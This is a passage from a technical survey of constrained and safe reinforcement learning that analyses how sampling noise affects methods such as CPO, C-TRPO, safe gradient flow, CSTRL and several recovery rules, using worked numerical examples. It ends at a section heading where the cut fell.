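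For a fixed weight, they prove that the gradient of the barrier objective eventually falls below a threshold that does go to zero with the noise. They also provide a stopping test that needs no unknown problem constants. Under further conditions, the method can identify which variables end up at their bounds as the weight decreases, despite the noise. An operator is in this easier situation if the only limits are on the settings themselves, such as a maximum valve opening, rather than on temperature or expected cost.

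Curtis, Jiang and Wang (2024), in *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization*, allow nonlinear inequality constraints but assume that the solver can compute them exactly. Only the gradient of the objective is noisy. Their algorithm lowers the barrier weight at every iteration on a fixed schedule, along with a minimum slack θ that every iterate must keep, and does not try to solve each barrier problem first.

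The method needs a strictly feasible start. It also makes the non-standard assumption that, whenever an iterate is close to a constraint boundary, some direction both improves the barrier objective and leads sufficiently far away from the boundary. Noisy constraint values would undermine the schedule that takes the slack θ to zero. With errors of up to ε, the solver could confirm a slack of θ only where the measured slack was at least θ + ε, so it could not safely approach that limit.

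*A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (Fang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses slack variables so that the starting point need not be feasible. It also replaces the fixed schedule for the barrier weight with a test. After each iteration, the algorithm takes a fresh estimate of the objective's gradient and lowers the weight only if the current barrier problem looks nearly solved. The estimates must become more accurate as the weight falls, and the probabilities that they miss the required accuracy must have a finite sum over the run. Under these and other standard conditions, with probability one, the weight goes to zero and every limit point of the iterates at which the algorithm lowers it satisfies the first-order conditions of the original problem.

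This guarantee is possible because the solver can make its objective estimates as accurate as the test requires and the test uses exact constraint values, neither of which was true for Curtis, Dezfulian and Wächter.

### Noisy constraints without a barrier

Oztoprak and Byrd (2026), in *A Noise Tolerant SQP Algorithm for Inequality Constrained Optimization*, return to noisy constraints with known error bounds, but without a barrier. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) solves a series of quadratic approximations with linearized constraints. Noise can make these constraints impossible to satisfy together, so the algorithm first finds the smallest violation that a step of limited length can achieve, then allows that much violation in the approximation.

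They measure infeasibility by how much of the violation such a step could remove according to the linear model. If all the noise bounds are at most ε, the iterates keep returning to a region where this measure is at most of order √ε. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the bound on the measure improves to order ε, and the iterates keep returning to a region close to optimality. Unlike the interior-point theorem, this result covers infinitely many iterates. However, the measure can also be small at an infeasible point where no small move reduces the violation.

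One example shows how noise can prevent the stronger result. At the solution, both components of one constraint's gradient are 0.01. Noise of the same size can cancel the gradient completely, so the solver may detect a violation but find no direction that reduces it. Without noise, the algorithm never increased its penalty on violations, but with noise chosen to cause this cancellation, the penalty kept growing. A steadily growing penalty, or a merit parameter τ that keeps falling, is therefore a reason to check whether the derivative estimates are too noisy.

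On small test problems, the errors in feasibility and objective value clearly depended on the noise level. The algorithm rarely needed more than 100 iterations to get within about twice the noise bound of its final result, so most of the 1,000 iterations in each run improved the result little. Oztoprak and Byrd returned the point with the lowest noisy violation among the last 100. Selecting on noisy readings in this way favours points whose violation is underestimated, but a noise bound that holds at every point also holds at the selected one.

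Oztoprak and Byrd point to a separate SQP method, with a different kind of analysis, for random constraint noise that may be unbounded. Batch averages with normal errors have this kind of noise.

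## Updating a policy inside an estimated feasible set

Like the SQP solvers, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) replaces the problem at each iteration with a simpler one that has linear constraints. Unlike them, it normally accepts a new policy only if the cost predicted from the latest batch is within the limit. C-TRPO and the safe gradient flow methods also limit how much of the slack one update can use. All of these methods estimate the feasible set from sampled episodes, so an error in the slack also shifts the set's boundary.

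### The cost that CPO predicts

To apply the constraint exactly, CPO would have to know the true cost of policies it has never run. Achiam and colleagues replace the true cost with a surrogate that needs only episodes from the current policy π, and require

C(π) + E[A꜀(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here A꜀ is the cost advantage, defined like PPO's reward advantage with cost in place of reward. The actions a come from the new policy, but the states s come from the old one. If the states also came from the new policy, the left side would be its exact cost, so the surrogate's only error comes from the change in which states the policy visits.

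The trust region limits that change. It contains the policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, is at most φ. If the new policy π′ satisfies the surrogate constraint, its true cost is at most

d + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's action has in any state.

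The last term is the product of three factors. A KL divergence of φ allows the action probabilities to differ by at most √(φ/2) on average, in total variation distance. Over a long episode, this can shift the distribution of visited states by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that difference. Each unit of shift changes the expected advantage by at most ε, and the surrogate divides this change by 1 − γ.

With φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the term is 1,400ε, the same factor as in the bound for MICE. If the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, a policy's discounted cost can't be above 100, so it can't exceed a limit of 25 by more than 75. Once ε is above 0.054, the bound allows a larger excess than that and so rules nothing out. This happens if the new policy adds about a twentieth of one unsafe step, starting from just one state.

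Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a real guarantee, which adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. They did not use it because its steps could be very small. With ε = 0.1 and a slack of 2, even a step that the surrogate predicts will add no cost could have a divergence of at most about two millionths, nearly 5,000 times smaller than 0.01.

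### Computing and checking a CPO step

For a neural network, the surrogate problem is still too hard to solve directly. CPO therefore uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence:

maximize gᵀΔ, subject to bᵀΔ ≤ s and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ φ.

Δ is the change in the parameters, g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, s is the slack and H is the Fisher information matrix. The solution has the form

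Δ = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ,

where λ sets the length of the step and ν is the price of cost relative to reward. A Lagrangian method adjusts its price gradually, but CPO computes ν from scratch at every update. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a fixed price of 1 led to very high costs, while a price of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. The matrix is too large to invert, so CPO approximates the product with H⁻¹ iteratively. *CSPO* gives the expense of this computation as a reason to prefer simpler methods.

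The approximations can make the step too long. CPO therefore recalculates the surrogate cost from the batch and shortens the step until the constraint holds. If the estimated violation is larger than √(2φbᵀH⁻¹b), no step in the approximate trust region can remove it, and CPO takes a recovery step instead.

This backtracking check corrects errors in the linear approximation but cannot correct sampling errors, because it uses the same batch. In the running example, with a cost limit of 25 and 50 episodes per batch, suppose the true cost is 23 and the batch average is 21. CPO computes a slack of 4 and can choose a policy with a predicted cost of 25. Even if the predicted change in cost is exact, the new policy's true cost is 27.

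If the trust region is wide enough for every update to reach the estimated limit, about half of the new policies violate the true limit. With a standard error of 2.83, those policies exceed the true limit by about 2.3 on average. Like the bound for MICE, CPO's violation bound leaves out sampling errors in both the cost and the advantages. Errors in the advantages increase the violations because the optimizer tends to select changes whose cost is underestimated in the batch.

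To prevent violations caused by sampling errors, Achiam and colleagues proposed tightening the constraint by adding to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their experiments, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without this addition, and the addition removed almost all of the remaining violations. But the size of this margin depends on the learned model, so it doesn't automatically grow when the batch is small. The margin from the normal bound does grow as the batch shrinks, and at 6.6 it would reduce violations caused by errors in the average cost to about 1% of updates.

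CPO's trust-region machinery also works with other constraints; *TRC* (2023), for example, uses it to limit a measure of tail risk.

### A trust region that shrinks near the limit

CPO takes an ordinary trust region and cuts off the part it predicts to be unsafe. Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), from *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic et al., 2024), instead reshapes the region by adding a barrier term to the divergence, so that the region contains only safe policies.

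With a logarithmic barrier of weight β, the added term can take the form

β(r − 1 − ln r),

where r is the new slack divided by the old slack. The term grows without bound as r approaches zero, so with exact values no policy in the trust region reaches the limit. For β = 1 and φ = 0.01, the slack can fall by at most 13.5% in one update, and by less if the ordinary divergence uses up part of the allowance. That is a fall of 2.7 from a slack of 20, but only 0.27 from a slack of 2. With a smaller β the barrier matters only very close to the limit, and the trust region approaches the one in CPO.

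Using a fixed fraction of the slack makes the method less sensitive to overestimates. At a true slack of 2, CPO can cross the limit whenever the batch overestimates the slack. C-TRPO, with the settings above, can cross it only if the estimate is at least 14.8, which is 4.5 standard errors too high. At a true slack of 0.5, however, an estimate of 3.7 is enough, and about 13% of batches give an estimate at least that high. These figures assume that the algorithm predicts the change in cost correctly.

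Underestimates only make the step more cautious, unless the estimated slack is negative. The logarithm is then undefined, as in IPO.

*Embedding Safety into RL* states that the exact update would never violate the constraint if it started from a safe policy. But an algorithm cannot compute that update exactly, and errors in the divergence can move the policy out of the feasible set. The practical version uses a surrogate divergence, with a quadratic approximation of the trust region, and switches to a recovery step when the policy is unsafe. The zero-violation result does not apply to this version, although reshaping the trust region still reduces the damage from many estimation errors.

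### Safe gradient flow

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include the number of episodes in the safety guarantee itself. "Anytime" means that the operator can stop the algorithm after any update and have a safe policy. Their method, RL-SGF, chooses the parameter change Δ that maximizes

∇R·Δ − ‖Δ‖²/(2h), subject to ∇C·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ αhs,

where h is the step size and α controls how quickly the policy may approach the limit.

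The quadratic term in the constraint accounts for curvature. With the smoothness constant M from LB-SGD, a step Δ raises the cost by at most ∇C·Δ + M‖Δ‖²/2. If h ≤ 1/M, the left side of the constraint is at least as large as this bound, so the cost rises by at most αhs and the remaining slack is at least (1 − αh)s. With αh = 0.5, this is the same guarantee as LB-SGD's half-slack rule, but the update never divides by the slack.

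The permitted steps form a ball in parameter space, with its centre at −h∇C and a radius of

h√(‖∇C‖² + 2αs).

RL-SGF takes the point in this ball closest to the ordinary gradient step, h∇R. When the constraint affects the step, the result is h(∇R − u∇C)/(1 + u) for some u > 0. A larger u turns the step towards lower cost and shortens it. At zero slack, every nonzero step in the ball lowers the predicted cost. The ball can still exist when the estimated slack is slightly negative, so the method can often recover without a separate rule.

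With sampled data, both the slack and the cost gradient contain errors. An error in the slack changes the predicted cost by the same amount, while an error in the gradient has its effect multiplied by the length of the step. The update has a reserve of

(1 − αh)ŝ + ½(1/h − M)‖Δ‖²

to absorb them. If neither error is larger than e, the reserve divided by 1 + ‖Δ‖, the next policy is feasible.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a number of episodes. For the slack, the algorithm needs

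n > 2B² ln(1/δ)/e²,

where B bounds the absolute discounted cost of an episode. The gradient has a similar condition, which also grows with the number of parameters. If the batch satisfies both, Mestres and colleagues state that the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The algorithm can check these conditions only after collecting the batch, because e depends on the estimates. For a batch of fixed size, the probability that the conditions hold but the next policy is unsafe is at most 2δ. Mestres and colleagues advise adding episodes until the conditions hold. An operator who follows this advice should divide δ among the successive checks, since each check is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass.

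### Required episodes and episodes used

In the first navigation experiment, a point-like robot had to reach a target in a square area with five obstacles. Each episode had 51 steps, γ was 0.98, and the cost limit was zero. A step inside an obstacle or outside the area cost 0.99, and a safe step had a negative cost, as low as −0.01 far from the obstacles. The slack could therefore never exceed 0.32, although an episode's cost could reach almost 32.

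In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) extended the method to several constraints and to data from earlier policies. They tested this version, RSGF-RL, on another navigation task and on balancing a pole on a cart without hitting a wall.

The table compares the number of episodes collected per update in each paper with the number that paper's slack condition requires for 90% confidence in a single update. The requirements assume that every episode comes from the current policy, that the slack has its largest possible value and that the steps are very short. Halving the slack would quadruple the required number of episodes.

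| Experiment | Share of slack an update may use (αh) | Largest possible slack | Episodes required | Episodes collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SGF, point robot | 50% | 0.32 | 235,000 | 100 |
| RL-SGF, wheeled robot | 90% | 1.6 | 216,000 | 200 |
| RSGF-RL, point robot | 90% | 0.32 | 7.2 million | 100 |
| RSGF-RL, cart and pole | 0.01% | 12.7 | 600 | 15 |

In the first experiment, guaranteeing that a single update gives a feasible policy would take more episodes than the 150,000 used in the entire run of 1,500 updates. To keep all 1,500 policies feasible with 90% confidence, the union bound raises the requirement to about 808,000 episodes per update, or 1.2 billion in total.

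Reducing the fraction αh from 90% to 50% cuts the number of episodes required by a factor of 25, but reducing it from 50% to almost zero cuts the number by only another factor of four. The cart-and-pole task needs far fewer episodes mainly because a safe step there can earn a credit of 0.1, which makes the slack larger relative to the cost of a violation.

The gradient condition is much stricter. For the first experiment's 800 parameters, it requires about 290 billion episodes even if no derivative of the log-probability of an action exceeds 1. Much of this number comes from the way the proof divides the reserve, which requires the gradient estimate to be as accurate as the slack estimate. For a step of length 0.01, a gradient error could be 100 times larger than a slack error and have the same effect on the cost. Allowing that larger error would reduce the number of episodes by a factor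 of 10,000.

In the first experiment, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies had an estimated cost within the limit, averaged over five runs, despite the small batches. The figure was 99.88% for CPO, and 27% and 85% for two versions of a Lagrangian method. With ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies appeared unsafe, and with 400 none did. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be conservative for this task.

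They probably are. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, and the formula also assumes a range about twice as wide as the real one. If the standard deviation of an episode's cost were 1, the normal approximation would require only about 105 episodes for the same error in the slack. That would be too few if collisions were rare but lasted for many steps.

The success rates also need some caution because Mestres and colleagues classified a policy as safe if its estimated cost was within the limit, so any violation the estimate missed counted as a success. The constraint was fairly loose too. According to the paper, as γ approaches 1, satisfying the constraint ensures that a trajectory avoids the obstacles with a probability of more than 1 − 50β, where β is the largest credit for a safe step. This bound is only 50% for the first robot, where β = 0.01. For the wheeled robot, where β = 0.05,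 the bound is negative and so gives no guarantee.

### Convergence and older episodes

Mestres and colleagues prove that at least one iterate of RL-SGF comes close to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, and that better estimates bring it closer. For RSGF-RL, they prove that the whole sequence of iterates approaches the set of such points with probability one. The second result requires step sizes that go to zero but have an infinite sum, and estimation errors in the update that go to zero, so the batches generally have to keep growing. Both results also require regularity conditions on the constraints.

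RSGF-RL reduces the number of new episodes needed by reweighting old ones. It multiplies an old episode's cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's at every step. Only episodes from very similar policies are useful for the guarantee, because the product of these ratios can become very large. If the policies' log-probabilities differ by at most 0.01 at each of 51 steps, the weight is at most 1.7 and the worst-case number of episodes required rises by a factor of 2.8. If they differ by up to 0.1, the weight can reach 164 and the factor is about 27,000.

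In the navigation test, the reweighted version performed about as well as the version that used only new data. It did much better when Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. But clipping biases the estimates, and the safety theorem assumes unbiased ones, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the version that performed best.

### Projection onto a set built from confidence bounds

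*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a smaller class of problems. With high probability, every policy that its algorithm, CSTRL, runs has an expected cost within the limit, and the returned policy approaches the best feasible one. The result requires finite numbers of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a known policy that satisfies every constraint with slack. In the basic version, the operator must also know that policy's exact expected cost. The algorithm can balance several rewards, but the safety argument is the same for a single reward.

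CSTRL represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy visits each combination of state, action and next state at each step. Expected cost is linear in these frequencies, so the feasible set is convex, though it would not generally be convex in a neural network's parameters. The algorithm uses visit counts to build confidence intervals for the costs and transition probabilities.

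After an update that favours high reward, CSTRL projects the result onto the occupancy measures that could be feasible according to these intervals. The projection is optimistic because it uses lower confidence bounds on the costs. This keeps the best feasible policy in the set while data are still scarce, but also admits unsafe policies.

To restore safety, CSTRL calculates an upper bound U on the projected policy's cost. If U exceeds the limit, the algorithm chooses at random between the known safe policy and the new one at the start of each episode. It picks the safe policy with probability

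(U − d)/(U − C₀),

where C₀ is the safe policy's cost. This is just enough to bring the upper bound on the expected cost down to d.

Suppose d = 25, C₀ = 15 and an episode has 100 steps that each cost between 0 and 1. Nothing is known about the new policy at first, so U is 100 and CSTRL runs the safe policy with probability 88%. The probability falls to 50% if more data reduce U to 35, and to 17% if they reduce it to 27. If the projection has no solution, CSTRL runs the safe policy for the whole episode.

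The guarantee therefore covers the expected cost averaged over the random choice of policy, not the expected cost of each policy the algorithm might choose. At U = 35, half the episodes may use a policy with an expected cost of 35. That is acceptable for an energy budget, but much less so for a robot working near people.

With T rounds of learning, the gap to the best feasible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds. Ni and Kamgarpour's log-barrier method needs ε⁻⁶ samples, but it can handle policies that a table cannot represent. CSTRL's bound also contains the factor

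H³|S|^(3/2)√|A| · H²/(d − C₀)²,

where H is the number of steps and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the safe policy's slack multiplies the number of rounds by 16. With 100 steps, 100 states, ten actions and a slack of 10, a gap of 10 would take about 10²¹ rounds, even without the constants and logarithms.

Li and colleagues also relax the assumption that a safe policy and its cost are known. If the operator has a safe policy but does not know its cost, the algorithm first runs it repeatedly to get an upper bound on the cost. In the example, with a million rounds planned and δ = 1%, this takes at most about 16,000 episodes and keeps the zero-violation guarantee. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to find one by trial. It may violate the constraint during this search, but with high probability the total violation stays below a bound that does not grow with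 the length of the run.

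## Recovering after an estimated violation

When no update in the trust region would bring the predicted cost within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows. This is sensible if the violation is real, but in the running example, with a cost limit of 25 and 50 episodes per batch, a policy with a true cost of 23 appears to violate the limit in 24% of batches.

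### The standard recovery step

With a linear cost and a quadratic trust region, the recovery step solves

minimize bᵀΔ, subject to ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ φ.

As before, Δ is the change in the parameters, b is the cost gradient, H is the Fisher information matrix and φ is the size of the trust region. At the solution, the gradient of bᵀΔ + λ(½ΔᵀHΔ − φ) is zero, so Δ = −H⁻¹b/λ. Because the cost is linear, the best step goes all the way to the edge of the trust region. Setting ½ΔᵀHΔ equal to φ gives λ = √(bᵀH⁻¹b/(2φ)), and therefore

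Δ = −√(2φ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

CPO starts recovery when the estimated violation exceeds D = √(2φbᵀH⁻¹b), which is also the predicted fall in cost from the recovery step. The step has the same length whether the estimated violation is just above D or ten times D.

The loss of reward depends on how closely the reward gradient g and the cost gradient b align. Let

ρ = gᵀH⁻¹b/√(gᵀH⁻¹g · bᵀH⁻¹b),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A recovery step lowers the predicted reward by a fraction ρ of the largest gain possible in the same trust region. In the toy problem where reward and cost both equal x, ρ is 1, so each recovery step undoes one full reward step.

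CPO transitions smoothly to recovery. When the apparent violation is a fraction f of D and ρ = 0.5, the best update achieves 87% of the largest possible reward gain at f = 0 and 50% at f = 0.5. At f = 1, it reduces reward by 50% of that largest gain, as the recovery step does. CRPO is an earlier method that alternates between maximizing reward and minimizing cost. Both CRPO and C-TRPO switch as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, so a tiny error in the estimate can replace a full reward step with a full cost step.

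Ignoring reward during recovery can also permanently limit the reward a policy earns when the cost limit is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give a two-state example in *SB-TRPO*. Reaching the second state earns the reward, but one of the two actions there can incur a cost. The best policy enters the second state and always takes the safe action. The recovery step reduces the cost partly by making the policy less likely to enter that state, and no later CPO update raises that probability. If the initial policy enters 10% of the time, CPO can never earn more than 10% of the best reward, even with exact values. The problem is less severe with a positive limit, because the algorithm can increase reward again once the cost is within the limit.

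### False alarms, missed violations and switching

Noise affects the direction of the recovery step as well as the decision to take it. The step always has full length, even if the estimated cost gradient is mostly noise. Suppose the noise is as large as the true gradient and roughly perpendicular to it, as noise usually is when there are many parameters. The algorithm then predicts a fall in cost 1.41 times what an equally long step along the true gradient would give, but the actual fall is only 0.71 times that amount, half the prediction.

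The simplest rule starts recovery whenever the batch average is above 25. If the true cost stays at 23, each fresh batch wrongly triggers recovery with probability 0.24, so the algorithm changes mode between consecutive updates with probability 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36%. That is about 365 changes in 1,000 updates, although the policy never violates the limit.

When a noisy cost estimate misses a violation, the policy gets a reward update instead of a recovery update. This happens in 24% of cases for a policy with a true cost of 27, and it may raise the cost further. The same error can also end a recovery too early.

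Three remedies are common. A safety margin of 2 starts recovery at 23 instead of 25. Separate thresholds start recovery above 25 but end it only when the average is 21 or lower. Confirmation with a fresh batch starts recovery only if a second set of 50 episodes also averages above 25. The table compares the three. Its last column is calculated by assuming that every reward update raises the true cost by 0.1 and every recovery step lowers it by 0.1, so the cost settles where reward updates and recovery steps are equally common.

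| Rule | True cost 23: updates in recovery | True cost 23: updates that change mode | True cost 27: updates that pursue reward | Where the true cost settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 25 | 24% | 36% | 24% | 25 |
| Safety margin of 2 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 23 |
| Separate thresholds, 25 and 21 | 50% | 24% | 2% | 23 |
| Confirmation by a fresh batch | 6% | 11% | 42% | 26.5 |

The safety margin prevents true violations, but the policy settles at the new threshold, where the algorithm still changes mode in half of all updates. With separate thresholds, the policy settles at the same cost of 23 and the algorithm changes mode half as often. However, each false alarm lasts longer. At a true cost of 23, false alarms average about four updates, compared with 1.3 for the single threshold.

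Requiring a second batch to confirm a violation looks best for a policy whose true cost stays at 23, but it also makes recovery harder to trigger for infeasible policies. If reward updates keep pushing the cost up, the policy settles 1.5 above the limit under this rule. Using 100 episodes for every check would be safer, since it reduces both the false alarm rate at a true cost of 23 and the missed violation rate at 27 from 24% to 16%. An operator who still wants confirmation should combine it with a margin and base the decision on the second batch alone, because the first was selected for its high average.

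With a single threshold, the switching would continue even if the estimates were exact, because the policy would cross the limit in one update and return in the next. Exact estimates would make separate thresholds far more effective, because with steps of 0.1 the policy would take about 40 updates to move from one threshold to the other. In the running example, the gap of 4 between the thresholds is only 1.4 standard errors, so noise often moves the estimate across it when the true cost has hardly changed.

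The step sizes also affect where the policy settles. If a recovery step lowers the cost three times as much as a reward update raises it, only a quarter of updates need to be recovery steps. With a single threshold, the policy then settles at a cost of about 23.1. The gap between this cost and the limit is a hidden safety margin, which shrinks as the batch grows. With 200 episodes, the policy would settle at about 24.

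### Keeping reward in the update

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, limit the average cost per step instead of the discounted sum. To protect reward during recovery, they combine the normalized cost and reward directions:

Δ = −√(2φ)[t H⁻¹b/√(bᵀH⁻¹b) + (1 − t) H⁻¹g/√(gᵀH⁻¹g)].

With t = 1 this is the standard recovery step, and their default is t = 0.75. They say the aim is to stay close to the current policy's reward, but the minus sign also applies to the reward direction, so the second term lowers reward. Unless ρ is 1, the formula as printed therefore gives a smaller predicted fall in cost and a larger predicted loss of reward than the standard step. Reversing the sign of the reward term would produce the intended compromise.

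As described, the line search shortens the step until the policy satisfies the original constraint, and makes no update if it fails within a fixed number of attempts. Recovery starts because the algorithm found no feasible step, so an implementation that follows this description literally may leave the policy stuck. It is better to accept any step that lowers the estimated cost.

SB-TRPO, the method of Wagner and colleagues, avoids a separate recovery phase. At each update, the algorithm:

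1. computes the full trust-region step that most increases reward;
2. computes the full step that most reduces cost, with a predicted fall of D;
3. mixes the two with just enough of the cost step to reduce the predicted cost by at least βD;
4. shortens the result if the estimated cost would rise or the policy would leave the trust region.

The mix is the ACPO formula with the sign of the reward term reversed and a new t chosen at every update. With β = 1 and a cost limit of zero, the idealized rule reproduces both phases of CPO. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75, which leaves some of the policy change for increasing reward. In their two-state example, this lets the algorithm make the unsafe action less likely instead of just avoiding the second state.

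The table shows the predicted effects for ρ = 0.5. It gives changes in reward relative to the largest possible gain, and changes in cost relative to the largest possible reduction, D.

| Update | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recovery | −50% | −100% |
| ACPO as printed, t = 0.75 | −63% | −88% |
| ACPO with the reward sign reversed, t = 0.75 | −13% | −63% |
| SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 | −25% | −75% |
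| Best possible step with SB-TRPO's cost reduction | +20% | −75% |

SB-TRPO still loses reward here because mixing two full steps gives a shorter step that doesn't use the whole trust region. The mix raises the predicted reward only if β is below 1 − ρ, so at β = 0.75, ρ must be below 0.25. The best possible step would raise it for ρ up to 0.66. Wagner and colleagues chose the mix because solving for the best step directly can be numerically fragile.

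SB-TRPO still depends on a noisy gradient, even though it has no threshold for a noisy cost to cross. In the main version, which has no critic, a batch without accidents gives a cost gradient of zero, so the algorithm takes a full reward step. If 1% of episodes have accidents, as in the earlier example, this happens in 61% of 50-episode batches.

The method is also designed for a cost limit of zero. With a limit of 25, it would keep lowering the cost of a policy that was already at 15. It therefore suits a collision constraint better than an energy budget.

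### Correcting in proportion to the violation

The June 2026 paper *CSPO* starts from a different question: what is the smallest parameter change that returns the policy to the limit? If v is the estimated violation, the problem is

minimize ½‖Δ‖², subject to v + bᵀΔ = 0,

and its solution is Δ = −vb/‖b‖². Unlike the standard recovery step, this correction gets shorter as the violation shrinks. It is also shorter where the cost is steep, since a small parameter change is enough there.

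Because gradient estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation at a time. It does this through a penalty,

(α/2) · max(0, v)²/(‖b‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. CSPO adds the penalty to a Lagrangian method, so the update also contains the reward gradient and the usual multiplier.

A small false alarm causes a fairly small correction. An estimated average cost of 25.5 leads to a correction for a violation of 0.5, not a full-length step. When the true cost is 23, the correction is sized to lower the cost by about 0.4α per update, averaged over all batches. Noise in the gradient usually makes ‖b‖² too large and the correction too weak. An unusually small estimate of ‖b‖² makes the correction too strong, so CSPO limits the scaling factor 1/(‖b‖² + ε) to a fixed range and smooths it over successive updates.

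An adaptive version sets α to the estimated violation v divided by the cost limit, capped at 1. In the running example, the intended reduction is then v²/25, which is 0.16 for an apparent violation of 2 and 4 for one of 10. This is a sensible default under noise because small apparent violations are the most likely to be false.

### Returning to a stored policy

An algorithm can also store an earlier policy and return to it after an apparent violation. The evidence that the stored policy is safe comes from an earlier test, so the current batch affects only the decision to return. In the running example, a test on 541 fresh episodes with a margin of 2 would limit the chance of storing an infeasible candidate to 1%, under the normal approximation.

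The batch average alone is a poor trigger for returning to a stored policy. At a true cost of 23, a threshold of 25 would cause a return about every four updates, each time losing all progress since that policy was stored. A threshold of 31.6, which allows for the 6.6 margin of the normal bound, reduces false returns at 23 to about one in 850 updates. With this higher threshold, the algorithm detects a true cost of 35 in 88% of batches but takes 19 updates on average to detect one of 27. Returning to a stored policy therefore works best as a backup for large violations, alongside ordinary recovery for small ones.

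After returning, the algorithm should take smaller steps or collect larger batches. Otherwise, it may well repeat the path that led to the violation.

### What the proofs cover

Returning to a stored policy that has passed a safety test gives a guarantee that holds under sampling noise, except with the test's error probability. This guarantee covers the policy after the return and does not limit how many violations occur before the alarm. CSTRL, which chooses randomly between a known safe policy and a new one, has a stronger guarantee that covers all of learning.

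The proofs for the other rules assume exact quantities. Agnihotri and colleagues bound the violation after their main constrained update starts from an infeasible policy, and the bound grows with the current violation. It does not cover the mixed recovery step. For finite problems with exact updates, the SB-TRPO convergence theorem shows that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and, for β below 1, that the reward converges to the best available at that cost. The theorem for the practical version requires exact gradients, and its guarantee that reward does not fall holds only if ρ is zero or negative.

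CSPO's penalty is zero at every feasible policy, so with exact values it leaves the first-order solutions of the original problem unchanged. With noisy estimates, the average correction at a true cost of 23 is not zero, so CSPO also adds an implicit safety margin. Even with exact values, the analysis guarantees progress only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. *CSPO* lists noisy cost gradients as a limitation.

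Under noise, then, all three are heuristics, and so are the separate thresholds unless the operator adds a confidence bound.

### Ablations of the recovery rule

*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of recovery. The method uses separate thresholds. During recovery, it looks for the largest cost reduction that does not lower the predicted reward. If no such update would bring the cost within the limit, it chooses the feasible update that loses the least reward. On PointCircle, which rewards a simple robot for moving in a circle but penalizes it for straying too far, the cost rose to 15 without recovery, well over the limit. With recovery, the method met the limit but earned less reward. The comparison removes the thresholds and the recovery update together, so it cannot show which mattered. Xuan and colleagues have not proved that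 the method converges.

Agnihotri and colleagues varied t in the ACPO formula and report that t = 0.75 and t = 1 performed best across their tasks, although they also write that t = 1, the standard step, is not the best choice. These results are weak evidence for adding the reward direction, particularly with the sign as printed.

The 2025 experiments with SB-TRPO varied β between 0.6 and 0.9 on simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of zero. Higher values increased the share of episodes without any violation but reduced reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. Changing how the algorithm estimated advantages had a similar effect. A version with a learned critic was less safe at β = 0.75, but raising β to 0.8 made the two versions comparable.

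Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient on a task where a simulated car drives in a circle. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly around or above 90°, which they interpret as a sign that both methods spent considerable time in recovery. For SB-TRPO, it was mostly 60° to 70°. At the end of training, 99% of episodes were free of violations with both SB-TRPO and CPO, but SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5 and CPO only 0.96. The angles are indirect evidence of recovery, because CPO's ordinary update can also reduce reward if removing an apparent violation takes up most of the trust region. On the harder tasks, no method came close to perfect safety, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients.

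The most direct ablation of CSPO sets α to zero, which removes the correction and leaves an ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO. With a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds, the correction raised reward from 21.8 to 23.8 on a navigation task, and both versions stayed within the limit. On a hopping robot, it raised reward from 607 to 1,692, although results without the correction varied widely between seeds. The policy's mean cost there was only 7.1, well below the limit. In a separate test on the navigation task, a larger α restored feasibility faster but temporarily reduced reward.

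*CSPO* also reports that recovery took longer where the cost was steep, averaging 6.2 epochs on a simulated humanoid, compared with 2.3 in flat regions. The paper attributes this to deliberate caution. But steepness cancels out in the linear calculation, because a shorter step on a steeper slope removes the same fraction of the violation. The limits and smoothing on the scaling factor may explain the difference, or the violations may have been larger in steep regions.

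Noise also distorts the recovery measures. *CSPO* counts an epoch as a violation if its average cost exceeds the limit, and measures recovery time as the number of epochs before the average is back within the limit. In the running example, a policy that stayed at a true cost of 23 would always be feasible, yet it would score a violation frequency of 24% and a recovery time of 1.3 epochs. A policy that stayed at 27 would never recover, but would appear to do so after 4.2 epochs on average.

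## Setting safety margins from model error: Gaussian-process safe sets and control barrier functions

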